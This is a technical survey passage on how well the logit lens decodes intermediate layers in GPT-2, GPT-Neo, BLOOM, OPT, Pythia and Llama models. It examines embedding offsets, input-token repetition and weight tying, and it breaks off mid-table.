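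Early layers may lack the answer because attention has not yet brought "fleur" to the position of the quotation mark, but that alone would not make the decoding nearly uniform. A decoder with no context should predict common words. We can estimate the entropy of that prediction from the token frequencies that Gupta and colleagues measured on English Wikipedia. The ten most common tokens make up at least 23% of the text, and the thousand most common make up at least 60%, so the entropy is at most about 12 bits, even if the probability is spread evenly within each frequency group. This comparison is rough because the prompts are not English Wikipedia text, but it suggests that the logit lens does worse on these layers than a decoder that ignores them, and so that the decoder is at least part of the problem.

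A nearly uniform decoding is at least easy to recognize when a plot shows entropy. A plot of only the top guesses still shows a word for these layers, and that word looks like a prediction. Wendler and colleagues coloured each cell of their example plot by entropy, which makes it clear that the early words mean almost nothing. Colouring by entropy would not help with a lens that is confidently wrong.

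Token energy measures how closely a layer's vector aligns with the vectors in the unembedding matrix, compared with how closely those vectors align with each other. It stays at about 20% until layer 70. Much of the vector therefore lies in directions that hardly affect the logits, even in layers 41 to 70, where the lens gives a clear and confident answer, so a readable decoding can come from a small part of what the layer holds. Wendler and colleagues point out that the lens cannot show the rest, which may include the context and the answer's intended language.

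### Is an English word the wrong answer?

Whether "flower" counts as a good decoding depends on the measure. The model's final output gives nearly all its probability to 花, so the lens's "flower" at layers 41 to 70 doesn't match the top prediction, and its KL divergence from the final output is high. Both measures count these layers as failures of the lens. But "flower" has the right meaning, and the lens's answer changes with the prompt.

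Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens because it is trained to match the model's final output. It would learn to turn a layer's "flower" into 花, and the results would no longer show the English stage.

Wendler and colleagues think Llama 2 represents concepts in its middle layers that are not words in any language, rather than translating into English and then back out. They think these concepts lie closer to English words because the training data was mostly English. The low token energy supports their interpretation, since a vector that stood for the English word would point more strongly towards the token vectors. The lens can only output tokens, so it prints the nearest word even when a layer represents the idea of a flower rather than a word for it.

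The repetition task requires no translation, yet in German, French and Russian the English word still rose in probability first. In Chinese, the English and Chinese words rose together. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from tokenization, because all their Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French words, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian. On this view, the English stage results partly from which words the vocabulary contains.

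The prompts are also much simpler than ordinary text. Each has one correct answer, and the measurements come only from the last position. On English text, the middle layers could hold the same kind of concept and the lens would print the correct English word, so it would probably match the final output better than it does here.

Halawi and colleagues found a similar depth in Llama 2 7B with a different test. They compared prompts containing correctly labeled examples with prompts containing wrongly labeled ones. The lens's accuracy was similar for both in early layers and diverged at layers 13 to 17 of 32. So by about the middle of the model, the decodings depend on the content of the prompt. With wrong labels, the lens at layer 19 was more accurate than the full model on all 14 datasets. The full model is a weak baseline here, because the wrong labels lower its accuracy.

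### Llama 3.1

*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) applied the logit lens to Llama 3.1 70B and compared each layer's decoding with the final output on ten random problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. From around the middle of the model, the KL divergence between the two fell and the five most probable tokens increasingly matched the final five.

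They also measured the update each layer adds to the residual stream. At about the depth where the decodings improve, the updates become much smaller relative to the stream. Their direction changes too. The earliest layers mainly reinforce the stream, but for most of the first half the updates point slightly against it, which tends to erase what is there. In the second half, the updates point along the stream and strengthen it.

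Leaving out later updates of this kind does little harm to a logit lens reading, because they barely change the direction of the residual stream. But updates grow again in the last few layers, so even a reading from a late layer can miss a substantial change.

Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half of the model mostly refines a prediction. The lens results alone would not establish this, because the KL divergence would also fall if the prediction already existed in a form the lens couldn't read and the middle layers only converted it to the decoder's basis. Their layer-skipping experiments are stronger evidence. When they skipped a layer in the second half, the later layers' updates changed little, but the final output changed about as much as when they skipped an earlier layer. Skipping these layers at earlier positions also had little effect on later positions. Late layers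 therefore seem to adjust the current prediction without producing much that later layers or positions use.

Ten problems are a small sample, and all of them are mathematics. Little else measures the quality of the decodings on Llama 3.1. *LogitLens4LLMs* (2025) presents software that applies the lens to Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. In its example plot, layers 5 to 15 establish the general meaning and layers 20 to 30 determine the specific words. This shows that the method runs on these models, but one plot cannot show how often it gives good results.

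### Which results can be compared

Most of these tests used different text and different measures, so their numbers only support comparisons within a test.

| Test | Text | Measure | Models tested alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belrose and colleagues, perplexity | the Pile | lens perplexity | Pythia and GPT-NeoX-20B; GPT-2 with reservations |
| Belrose and colleagues, transfer | RedPajama and conversations | KL divergence per byte | Vicuna 13B only, with three decoders |
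| Halawi and colleagues | 14 classification datasets | calibrated accuracy | GPT-2 XL, four Pythia sizes, GPT-NeoX-20B, Llama 2 7B |
| Gupta and colleagues | English Wikipedia | how common the top guesses are | GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B |
| Wendler and colleagues | prompts with a one-word answer | probability of two words, entropy | Llama 2 7B, 13B and 70B |
| Csordás and colleagues | ten mathematics problems | KL divergence, overlap of top five | Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models |

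The perplexity curves for GPT-2 and Pythia are nearly comparable, because Belrose and colleagues used the same text and the same form of decoder for both. But Pythia was trained on the Pile and GPT-2 was not, so GPT-2 predicts this text less well even at its final layer. Their tokenizers also split text differently. It is safer to compare each layer's perplexity with the same model's final perplexity. For example, if a layer has a lens perplexity of 200 and the model's final perplexity is 20, the layer's perplexity is ten times higher, a loss of 3.3 bits per token.

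Nostalgebraist's plots are harder to compare with the later results, even for GPT-2. They show the output of LayerNorm before its learned scale and shift, whereas Belrose et al. and Halawi et al. apply the full final normalization.

The classification test uses the same datasets and scoring for all three families. Its eleven models also include EleutherAI's GPT-J and instruction-tuned versions of GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B. Prompts contained up to 40 examples, or up to 20 for GPT-2 XL because its context is shorter. The decodings were good enough for this test in all eleven models, which do not include GPT-Neo, BLOOM or OPT. Because BLOOM and GPT-Neo have high logit lens perplexities, Belrose and colleagues considered the method inapplicable to them and repeated the experiment on them with the tuned lens.

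The depths at which decodings become readable are not comparable across the families either. Each was reported as about the middle, but the tests used a passage of English prose for GPT-2, one-word answers for Llama 2 and mathematics problems for Llama 3.1. Ranking the three families would require measuring the KL divergence of the decodings from each model's own output on the same text, at several sizes per family, and none of these tests did that.

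## What goes wrong in GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT?

The logit lens fails on these families in two ways. In GPT-Neo, most layers decode to tokens with no visible connection to the text. In BLOOM 560M and OPT 125M, many layers decode to the latest input token. Repeating the input is not a useful prediction, but it shows that the decoder can still extract some information from the layer. GPT-Neo's decodings don't show this, so the two failures probably have different causes.

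### The 2021 notebook and the extended logit lens

nostalgebraist tested the lens on GPT-Neo in a second notebook, which an edit to *interpreting GPT* announced on 17 May 2021. According to the edit, the notebook covers models with 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters, including GPT-Neo and CTRL, a model that Salesforce released in 2019. It also looks separately at what the attention and feed-forward sub-layers contribute, and it tries a variant of the decoder that "dramatically helps with interpreting some models".

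Belrose and colleagues describe what happened with GPT-Neo. The plain logit lens failed to extract useful information from the family, so nostalgebraist extended it by keeping the model's last layer:

$$\text{LogitLens}^{\text{ext}}(h_\ell) = \text{Norm}\big(h_\ell + F_{\text{last}}(h_\ell)\big)\,W_U$$

The plain lens skips every layer after $\ell$. The extended lens skips all but the last, whose update $F_{\text{last}}$ it computes directly from $h_\ell$. This needs no training. It should help if the last layer converts the residual stream into the form that the decoder takes as input, for example by subtracting an offset present at all the earlier layers.

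The extension also makes the results harder to interpret. The last layer learned to process vectors from the layer directly before it, and training doesn't determine what it does with a vector from layer 5. It also contains attention, so it can bring in information from other positions. In the "plasma" example from GPT-2, an extended lens could print "plasma" at a layer that does not hold the word at that position, because the last layer's attention could copy it from earlier in the text. A good decoding from the extended lens shows only that the answer is within one layer's computation of $h_\ell$. At the input of the last layer, the extended lens reproduces the model's output exactly by construction, so agreement there is not evidence that it works.

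People who used the notebook disagree about how much the extension helped. They discussed it in *Understand IOI in GPT-Neo*, a 2022 forum thread about how GPT-Neo works out which name completes a sentence. The interpretability researcher Aryaman Arora wrote that the plain lens is "pretty decent" for GPT-2 models of various sizes but "basically useless" for GPT-Neo, where every layer before the last gives extremely unlikely tokens. He found the larger GPT-Neo models slightly better, with some partly readable layers. Another participant replied that, according to the notebook, the lens works on GPT-Neo if it includes the final layer. Belrose and colleagues call the extension "only partially successful".

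At the input of GPT-Neo's last layer, the plain logit lens gives exactly what the model would output if we deleted that layer. If the lens gives very unlikely tokens there, as Arora's description suggests, then deleting the layer would ruin the model. Belrose and colleagues found that deleting the last layer of Pythia 6.9B barely raised the perplexity. GPT-Neo therefore seems to depend on its last layer more than Pythia does, although this compares an informal description of one family with a measurement on another.

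The participant who replied to Arora had a similar idea. Removing the first feed-forward sub-layer of GPT-2 destroys the model's performance, while removing others does not, so the first is practically part of the embedding. The participant argued that it would not be surprising if a last layer could be part of the decoder in the same way. If so, the plain lens fails on GPT-Neo because it uses only part of the real decoder. But then the extended lens should work well at most layers, and in the largest GPT-Neo model it does not.

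### GPT-Neo 2.7B with the extended lens

Belrose and colleagues ran the extended logit lens on GPT-Neo 2.7B with text from the abstract of *Attention Is All You Need*. The lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of 32, but the tuned lens gave interpretable predictions in those earlier layers.

Both lenses kept the last layer and differ only in the trained affine map, so comparing them is a fair test of the map. Belrose and colleagues did not test the map on GPT-Neo without the last layer, so the comparison does not show whether the map would be enough alone. Layer 21 is a rough figure, because it comes from one excerpt and depends on what we accept as interpretable.

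Belrose and colleagues also used the tuned lens to repeat Halawi and colleagues' experiment with wrongly labelled examples on GPT-Neo 1.3B, GPT-Neo 2.7B and BLOOM 560M. The task was SICK, in which the model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In all three models, the tuned lens's accuracy peaked at about 0.40 to 0.45 in an early layer and fell to chance, about 0.33, at the final layer. The peak is modest, but it suggests that early layers contain some information about the right answer and that later layers override it because of the wrong labels. Arora had heard that trained probes recover good predictions from the middle layers of the larger GPT-Neo models, though he had not checked this himself.

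The strongest quantitative evidence of failure is the lens bias. For GPT-Neo 2.7B, the extended lens had a bias of about 4 to 5 bits in most layers, and it stayed biased until the end of the network. Each bit is a factor of two, so the lens gives tokens probabilities that are 16 to 32 times too low, on a geometric average that weights each token by how often the model predicts it. The tuned lens had a much lower bias.

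This bias also sets a minimum for the lens's average error on individual predictions. The KL divergence averaged over positions can't be smaller than the KL divergence between the averaged distributions, so it is also at least 4 to 5 bits at those layers.

Belrose and colleagues argue that a biased lens cannot show how a model's beliefs develop. A rational belief does not change in a predictable direction, because anyone who could predict the change should have made it already. If a lens gives the same tokens too low a probability in every text, we can predict, before seeing a new text, that their average probability will rise in later layers. Some of that rise therefore comes from the lens rather than from the model's processing of the text.

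GPT-Neo's lens bias is large, but we don't know how much larger it is than in a family where the logit lens works. The useful comparison would be with GPT-2 or Pythia at similar depths, but Belrose and colleagues plot the bias by layer only for GPT-Neo 2.7B. The bias is roughly 600 to 700 times the 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, but that figure compares the finished predictions of two models, and any lens on an early layer would look bad next to it.

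### The offset in GPT-Neo's embeddings

One possible source of the bias is a large vector shared by all of GPT-Neo's token embeddings. Arora found it while comparing GPT-Neo 125M with GPT-2 small, which is about the same size. He measured the cosine similarity between pairs of token embeddings, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The average was 0.960 in GPT-Neo and 0.225 in GPT-2.

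The other participant in the thread then found the reason. GPT-Neo's token embeddings have an average length of 11.4, and their mean has length 11. Subtracting the mean lowers the average cosine similarity from 0.93 to 0.0024. This participant was almost certainly Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, because the forum's list *All of Aryaman Arora's Comments + Replies* gives his name for the next reply in the same exchange.

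Nanda (2023) later used the finding in *Mech Interp Puzzle 1*, which gives code to reproduce it on 5,000 random tokens. He reports an average similarity above 0.9 for GPT-Neo and about 0.3 for GPT-2 small. These values differ slightly from the earlier ones, but the contrast between the models is the same.

We can predict the similarity from the lengths alone. Write the embedding of token $i$ as $e_i = m + d_i$, where $m$ is the mean embedding and $d_i$ is the token's difference from it. The squared length of a typical embedding is about $11.4^2 \approx 130$, of which the mean contributes $11^2 = 121$. That leaves 9 for $d_i$, so its length is about 3. Two embeddings should therefore have an average cosine similarity of about $121/130 = 0.93$, which matches the measurement.

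This offset affects the logit lens because GPT-Neo's embeddings are tied, so the decoder scores a vector against the same embeddings. If we leave out normalization and position vectors, decoding the input vector of token $i$ gives candidate $j$ the logit

$$e_i \cdot e_j = \underbrace{m\cdot m + d_i\cdot m}_{\text{same for every candidate}} + \underbrace{m\cdot d_j}_{\text{same for every input}} + \underbrace{d_i\cdot d_j}_{\text{depends on both}}$$

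The first two terms raise every logit equally, so the softmax cancels them. The third term favours certain tokens whatever the input is. Only the last term can make the input token the top prediction. It adds about 9 to that token's logit and much less to the others.

The third term can easily outweigh this. Because $m$ has a length of 11, a candidate gains 11 points for every unit $d_j$ extends in the direction of $m$. A candidate that extends about 0.8 further than the input token therefore gains about 9 points and ties with it. Such candidates evidently exist, because Arora found that decoding GPT-Neo's input embeddings "always" gives the token with the longest vector. In GPT-2 small, the same calculation nearly always returns the input token.

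An example with three tokens and realistic lengths shows the effect. The embeddings are A = (11, 3), B = (11, −3) and C = (12, 0), so all three share an offset of (11, 0), and C is slightly longer than the others. The last two columns show the result of subtracting (11, 0) from the vector before decoding, with the decoder unchanged.

| Input token | Logits for A, B, C | Top guess | Logits after subtracting the offset | Top guess |
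|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 130, 112, 132 | C | 9, −9, 0 | A |
| B | 112, 130, 132 | C | −9, 9, 0 | B |
| C | 132, 132, 144 | C | 11, 11, 12 | C |

With the offset, the lens prints C for every input, even though the input vectors are easy to tell apart. A lens that did this on real text would have a very high bias, because its average distribution would be concentrated on a few tokens.

The real lens differs from this calculation in two ways. First, it applies the final LayerNorm, whose learned scale could shrink the coordinates that make up the offset, and whose learned shift also favours some tokens over others. Second, GPT-Neo adds a position vector to each token embedding, and the forum measurements cover only the token embeddings. Nanda points out that an offset in the token embeddings is interchangeable with one in the position vectors, since the model only uses their sum. If the average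 position vector pointed in the opposite direction to the offset, it could cancel some or all of it before the first layer.

### Does the offset explain the later layers?

No published test shows that the embedding offset causes the failure in GPT-Neo's later layers. The offset was measured in the 125M model's embedding matrix, while the bias of 4 to 5 bits comes from the residual stream of the 2.7B model. The offset could explain the bias only if the larger model has a similar offset that lasts through most of the layers, and if the decoder is sensitive to it.

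A large offset in the residual stream doesn't by itself make the logit lens fail. A comment on *Mech Interp Puzzle 1* cites a 2021 finding by Cai and colleagues that GPT-2 small's intermediate vectors mostly fall into two clusters. Once each cluster is centred on zero, the average similarity between vectors drops close to zero at every layer. GPT-2's intermediate vectors therefore also share large common components, yet the logit lens reads GPT-2 reasonably well. An offset changes the ranking of tokens only if the decoder gives some tokens higher scores for it than others.

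The extended lens gives some evidence against the simplest version of the explanation, in which all the earlier layers carry the same offset and the last layer removes it by adding a fixed vector. If that were right, the extended lens would remove the offset completely, because it would include that vector at every layer. In GPT-Neo 2.7B, the extended lens still had a bias of 4 to 5 bits at most layers. Either the offset changes from layer to layer, or the last layer removes it only when the rest of its input resembles what it usually receives, or something else causes most of the bias.

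A simple, direct test would be to average the residual stream at each layer over many texts, subtract that average from the layer's vectors, add the last layer's average, and then apply the logit lens. If the decodings became readable, a fixed offset would explain the failure; otherwise, the layers would have to differ in some other way, such as a rotation. Belrose and colleagues report no results for a lens that corrects only for a constant, so we can't tell from the tuned lens's success on GPT-Neo whether its constant or its matrix mattered.

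It is also unclear why GPT-Neo learned an offset. Nanda has no "great story" for it, or for why other models differ so much, but he suggests that it may help control the scale of LayerNorm. A large constant component makes every vector about the same length, so LayerNorm divides each by about the same amount. He says the offset otherwise does the model little harm, because each layer can learn a constant to cancel it. Arora suspected that GPT-Neo's oddities might come from training without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network.

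### BLOOM 560M and OPT 125M return the input

Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens's top guess was often the input token in more than half of the layers of BLOOM 560M, which has 24 layers, and OPT 125M, which has 12. They show one example plot per model and do not give the share of positions at which this happens. In the BLOOM plot, the input token also had a very high probability at many layers and positions.

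GPT-2 has tied embeddings too, but its early layers almost never return the input.

When the lens confidently repeats the input token, its perplexity can become extremely high. Suppose it gives the input token a probability of 99% and spreads the remaining 1% evenly over the rest of BLOOM's 250,680 tokens. Whenever the next token differs from the current one, it gets a probability of about 0.00000004, for a perplexity of about 25 million. A uniform guess would have a perplexity of 250,680. By this measure, BLOOM's lens could look far worse than GPT-Neo's even if BLOOM's layers held just as much information about the next token.

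The layer may contain a prediction that the input token outweighs. Suppose each token has its own direction at right angles to the others, and a layer's vector is three parts "New" and one part "York". The lens gives "New" a logit of 3, "York" a logit of 1 and every other token 0. The top guess is the input, and the correct next word is second. Removing the input token from the ranking would then reveal the prediction. If the layer had no prediction yet, removing "New" would leave an arbitrary list. Belrose and colleagues don't report ranks for these models, so their results fit both cases.

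Subtracting a constant would not fix this failure, because the unwanted part of the vector differs for each input token. But a matrix can shrink the directions in which the layer stores the current token and strengthen those in which it stores a prediction, as long as these directions are different.

Belrose and colleagues measured the perplexity of the logit lens and the tuned lens on BLOOM 560M, each with and without the model's last layer. The tuned lens had substantially lower perplexity in both conditions. Keeping the last layer therefore does not replace the tuned lens's affine map in BLOOM, and they describe the tuned lens as "independent and complementary" to nostalgebraist's extension. This is the best-controlled comparison of the two corrections because all four lenses were tested with the same model, text and tokenizer.

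The tuned lens's lower perplexity shows that BLOOM's layers contain information that helps predict the next token and that the logit lens does not use. But that information may be little more than the identity of the current token. The tuned lens's matrix could learn which tokens usually follow it, and so turn the vector for "New" into high scores for "York" and "Zealand" even if the model had computed no prediction at that layer. Training the lens to match the model's own output does not prevent this, because the model also predicts "York" more often after "New". The tuned lens's advantage at layers where the logit lens returns the input token may therefore come partly from word-pair statistics stored in the tuned lens. Comparing it with a decoder given only the current token would show how much.

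The SICK result makes it unlikely that this is the whole explanation for BLOOM 560M. The correct label depends on the two sentences in the prompt, but if the prompts share a format, the last token before the answer is the same in every example. A decoder using only that token could not do better than chance. The tuned lens reached 0.40 to 0.45 in an early layer, so that layer must also contain information about the sentences.

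### Comparing perplexities across the families

Belrose and colleagues plot perplexity by layer for GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT together, but the results are not directly comparable because they did not use the same decoder or text for every family.

| Family | Last layer kept in the decoder | Evaluation text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | no | the Pile, which was not its training data |
| Pythia | no | held-out text from the Pile, its training data |
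| GPT-Neo | yes | held-out text from the Pile, its training data |
| OPT | no | OPT's own validation set |
| BLOOM 560M | tested both ways | the Pile, which was not its training data |

The difference in decoders matters most for GPT-Neo, whose curves show the extended lens. The plain lens would probably give higher perplexities, so comparing GPT-Neo's published curve with GPT-2's likely understates the gap between them. We also can't tell whether the extension suits GPT-Neo in particular, because Belrose and colleagues did not try it on GPT-2 or Pythia, whose decodings might also improve with an extra layer of computation.

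The choice of text also affects the results. Like GPT-2, BLOOM is at a disadvantage on the Pile, partly because the Pile is mostly English and BLOOM is multilingual. Belrose and colleagues evaluated OPT on its own validation set, which is not public. They could use it only because a member of the OPT team helped them train the lens, so other researchers cannot rerun that evaluation or run GPT-2 on the same text.

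These differences do not affect the contrast between the two kinds of failure, because both were seen with the plain lens. Belrose and colleagues found that it returned the input on OPT 125M, while Arora reports that it produced extremely unlikely tokens on GPT-Neo. The choice of decoder therefore cannot explain why the lens returns the input on one model and not on the other. But the curves do not reliably show how many times worse the lens is on GPT-Neo than on GPT-2 or OPT.

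### Larger OPT models

OPT 125M is the only OPT model that Belrose and colleagues name as a failure of the logit lens. They also measured larger OPT models, leaving out OPT 350M because of its post-LN design, and the tuned lens had much lower perplexity than the logit lens in these models too. They don't show example decodings for the larger models, so we don't know whether the logit lens also returns the input there. They also note that OPT models of different sizes are less consistent with each other than Pythia models are, so a difference between a small and a large OPT model may not be due to size.

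*Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) suggests one way size could matter. It studies the feed-forward sub-layers of OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. Each sub-layer contains thousands of neurons. A neuron adds its own fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by how active it is, so an inactive neuron adds nothing.

Voita and colleagues found many neurons in the first half of the models that respond only to particular tokens. They counted a neuron as a token detector if one to five tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activations and it was active at least 95% of the time when one of those tokens appeared. These tokens are usually variants of one word, such as "school", "School" and "schools". The 66B model has 5,351 token detectors, which together cover more than 10,000 tokens. Each layer mostly covers tokens that earlier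 layers do not.

To find out what these neurons do, Voita and colleagues multiplied each neuron's vector by the unembedding matrix. This gives every vocabulary token a score, which is negative if the neuron makes the token less likely. For example, a neuron in layer 10 that detects "school" raises the scores of "girl", "boy" and "district" and lowers those of "school" and its variants. Over 80% of token detectors lower the scores of the tokens that activate them. Voita and colleagues conclude that the model actively removes the current token while it adds candidates for the next one. The usual view had been that later updates gradually obscure the current token.

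A random vector would point away from any given token about half the time, so 80% is well above chance, but it does not mean that 80% of detectors exist to remove their token. The sign also does not measure how much of the token an update removes. An update could point away from "school" and still leave most of it in the residual stream.

The logit lens returns the input when the current token still dominates the residual stream, and token detectors are one mechanism that removes that token. Larger OPT models have more token detectors, and those with 13 billion parameters or more have many in the first layer. If this mechanism matters, the lens should return the input less often in larger OPT models and stop doing so at an earlier layer. This is an inference from two papers, and neither tests it, since Voita and colleagues did not apply the logit lens to the residual stream and Belrose and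 colleagues did not examine token detectors.

There are reasons to doubt this explanation. The detectors in OPT 66B cover about a fifth of the vocabulary, so other neurons or attention would have to remove the remaining tokens. Voita and colleagues also report no comparable count for GPT-2, where the lens stops returning the input almost immediately even though the models are far smaller than OPT 66B. If GPT-2 small has few token detectors, it must remove the current token some other way, and OPT 125M could have learned to do the same.

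Switching off the token detectors in a large OPT model would test whether they keep the input out of the decodings. If they do, the lens should start to return the input for the tokens they cover, but not for others.

Voita and colleagues' method also shows that OPT's early layers are at least partly readable with the final decoder. They decoded neuron vectors from layers 1, 5 and 10 of the 66B model with the same matrix that the logit lens uses, and got words related to the neurons' triggers. If these layers used a basis unrelated to the decoder's, the words would have looked random.

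Belrose and colleagues obtained a similar result on OPT 125M, where the logit lens mostly decodes the residual stream as the input. They decoded the vectors that individual neurons add, looked for those that produced toxic words, and switched off the 20 most toxic neurons. The share of toxic continuations fell from 50% to 43% when they chose the neurons with the logit lens, and to 39% with the tuned lens. Perplexity hardly changed. The same edit had no significant effect on GPT-2 medium, GPT-Neo 125M or two small Pythia models, so it does not necessarily work better on families whose layers the lens reads well. But the OPT 125M result shows that the logit lens can find meaningful directions even in a model whose layers it reads poorly.

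## Do shared input and output embeddings explain the differences?

Tied embeddings are a natural explanation for why the logit lens works on GPT-2. In a tied model, the residual stream starts as a row of the embedding matrix, and the model decodes the final vector with the same matrix. *interpreting GPT* calls this matrix a "dictionary" between tokens and vectors. If the dictionary is correct at the input and the output, and each layer changes the vector only a little, it should also be correct in between. An untied model has separate dictionaries for input and output, so its vectors have to change from one to the other at some point, and decoding them with the output dictionary should fail before that point.

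Some researchers plan their work on the assumption that tying (sharing input and output embeddings) matters, without testing it. McCormick, in *Patterns and Messages*, compares GPT-2 small's intermediate vectors with its vocabulary, but is unsure whether this can work for models like Llama 3, whose input and output vectors differ. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) covers an early and a middle layer of Gemma, which has tied embeddings, but only middle-to-late layers of Llama, where the residual stream best matches the unembedding matrix.

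### The hypothesis against the six families

| Family | Embeddings | Typical logit lens result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | tied | readable guesses from about the middle |
| GPT-Neo | tied | unrelated tokens at most layers |
| BLOOM (560M) | tied | often the input token |
| OPT (125M) | tied | often the input token |
| Pythia | untied | readable, but quality varies between models |
| Llama 2 | untied | nearly uniform in the first half, readable in the second |

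Tying the input and output embeddings is neither sufficient nor necessary for a readable logit lens. GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT tie them, but the lens is not readable on these models. GPT-Neo is the clearest counterexample because it shares nearly all of GPT-2's architecture, including the tied matrix. The lens is readable on Llama 2 and Pythia, which use separate input and output matrices.

The logit lens works on only one of the four families with tied embeddings, GPT-2, and on both untied families, Pythia and Llama, so these results don't suggest that tying helps. Tying could still help a little if some other problem outweighs the benefit in GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT. Comparing six families can't rule this out, because they also differ in training data, size and position encoding.

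Even GPT-2 fits the shared-embedding explanation badly. If the lens worked because of the shared matrix, the early layers should decode to the input token and the late layers to the prediction. nostalgebraist expected this pattern, with a gradual switch in the middle, but the input token was almost never the top-ranked token after the first layer. The lens reads GPT-2 best in the later layers, far from the input embedding, which are also the layers it reads in Llama 2.

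### What a shared matrix does not guarantee

In a tied model, the matrix row for "New" means that the current token is "New" at the input and that the next token is "New" at the output. After "New", the layers usually have to replace the first vector with another one, such as the vector for "York". Because the matrix is shared, the input and output use the same coordinates, but the vectors could still rotate in the early layers and rotate back in the late ones.

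A tied matrix is also poor at predicting the next token on its own. Suppose we remove all the layers and, for simplicity, the normalization and position vectors. If the input is token $i$, a tied model gives token $j$ the score $e_i \cdot e_j$, which equals $e_j \cdot e_i$. "Francisco" after "San" therefore gets the same score as "San" after "Francisco", although only the first is common. An untied model can learn different scores for the two orders because it uses $e_i \cdot u_j$, where $u_j$ is token $j$'s output vector. Even its raw input vector could therefore decode to a plausible next token.

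Nostalgebraist also suggested that GPT-2 might keep a token like "plasma" in the stream as "the kind of word that comes after plasma". The shared matrix can't provide that form by itself because of the symmetry, so GPT-2's layers would have to compute it.

Gu, Aleti and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Weight Tying*, point out a further problem: decoding with the transpose of the embedding matrix does not undo the embedding. If we turn a vector $h$ into logits and use those logits to add up the token embeddings again, we get

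$$h\,W_U W_E = h\,W_E^\top W_E$$

This returns $h$ only if $W_E^\top W_E$ is the identity matrix, so that the embeddings have the same total squared length in every direction. Ordinary training doesn't enforce this. GPT-Neo 125M is very far from meeting this condition because its embeddings share a large offset. Based on the measured lengths of the embeddings and their mean, the total squared length along the offset direction is about 10,000 times the average along the other directions.

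Gu and colleagues propose a different kind of tying that satisfies the condition by construction, and they expect it to make logit lens readings more reliable. Their experiments tested training stability, the match between input and output embeddings, and later fine-tuning, so the gain in reliability is still a prediction.

They also report a mismatch between the input and output sides of ordinary tied models, with cosine distances from 0.008 to 0.124. These numbers are hard to interpret because, by their description, they compared directions extracted from the embedding matrix with directions extracted from the transposed unembedding matrix. In an exactly tied model those matrices are the same, so the distance should be zero. The measurements are therefore not good evidence that tied models drift, though the argument about transposes doesn't depend on them.

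### How tying could change the kind of failure

Sharing input and output embeddings may still affect what a bad decoding looks like. This is an inference from the geometry of the embeddings, and that inference depends on how a token's input vector relates to its output vector in a model that doesn't share them.

Input and output embeddings are nearly unrelated in the untied models tested. Lopardo and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each token's input and output vectors, which averaged −0.001 in Pythia 2.8B and 0.012 in an untied OLMo-1B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI. Guha's *Representational Capacity* (2026) also found the vectors largely orthogonal in several untied models, and concluded that these models move their vectors from an input space to a separate output space. In a tied model the similarity is exactly 1. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) therefore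 uses tied models only as an upper limit, and studies Pythia to see how similar the two matrices become when a model learns them separately.

In the earlier example, a layer's vector is three parts "New" and one part "York", and the lens decodes it to "New" in a tied model because the leftover input outweighs the prediction. In an untied model with every input direction at right angles to every output direction, the lens would decode the same mix to "York". The three parts "New" are left over from the input, so they would add nothing to any logit, while the one part "York" is in output form and would give "York" a logit of 1.

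If the layer has no prediction yet, the tied model still returns "New", while the untied model gives every token about the same score. In a real untied model, the scores would differ slightly by chance, so the top guess would be an arbitrary token. Two random directions in Pythia 2.8B's 2,560 dimensions have a typical cosine similarity of about 0.02, and a few of the roughly 50,000 tokens will have a similarity to the leftover input several times larger.

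| What the layer holds | Tied | Untied |
|---|---|---|
| the input, no prediction | the input token, often confidently | an arbitrary token, with low confidence |
| the input and a weak prediction | the input token | the prediction |

Llama 2 fits this pattern. Its early layers decode to a nearly uniform distribution, as we would expect if they mostly hold input vectors that its decoder can't map back to tokens, though a rotation or some other mismatch could also produce this. BLOOM 560M and OPT 125M fit too, since both share input and output embeddings and the logit lens returns their input tokens.

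Tying does not make a model return the input, however. GPT-2's layers quickly remove or outweigh the input embedding, and GPT-Neo's offset can push other tokens above the input even when the residual stream still contains it. Training should also push a tied model to remove the input early, because text rarely repeats a token immediately. An untied model can leave the input in the stream without affecting its output. This pressure may explain why GPT-2 drops its input so quickly, but not why BLOOM 560M and OPT 125M keep theirs for more than half of their layers.

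One could test the inference by decoding Pythia's or Llama 2's early layers twice, once with the unembedding matrix and once with the transposed input embeddings. If only the second decoding returned the input token, the residual stream would still hold the input in a form that the logit lens misses. The other high-scoring tokens might also help identify a leftover input. In *Kronecker Embeddings*, Shravan (2026) examined six models, some tied and some untied, and found that the input embeddings closest to "run" mostly belonged to the same word with different capitals, spaces or punctuation. A tied model also uses its input embeddings for decoding, so a leftover "run" should raise the score of "Run" as well.

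When the logit lens decodes a layer of a tied model to the input token, the token may therefore just be left over from the embedding. In an untied model, the same output is probably a prediction that the model has written into the residual stream, for example that the text will repeat.

### A tied matrix resembles an output matrix

Lopardo and colleagues give the most direct evidence about how tying affects a model. They compared each tied model's single embedding matrix with the separate input and output matrices of a similar untied model. If the tied matrix were an even compromise between the input and output roles, it should resemble both matrices equally.

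The first pair is two training runs of OLMo-1B, a tied one released in February 2024 and an untied one released in July. The second pair is GPT-Neo 2.7B, which is tied, and Pythia 2.8B, which is not. Separately trained models use different coordinates, so even equivalent matrices would look unrelated if compared directly. Lopardo and colleagues therefore fitted a transformation from one matrix to the other, then measured the cosine similarity between each token's two vectors and averaged it over tokens. They tried a rotation, which preserves all lengths and angles, and a general linear map, which can also stretch.

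| Matrices compared | OLMo, rotation | OLMo, linear | GPT-Neo and Pythia, rotation | GPT-Neo and Pythia, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| untied output and tied | 0.669 | 0.719 | 0.507 | 0.637 |
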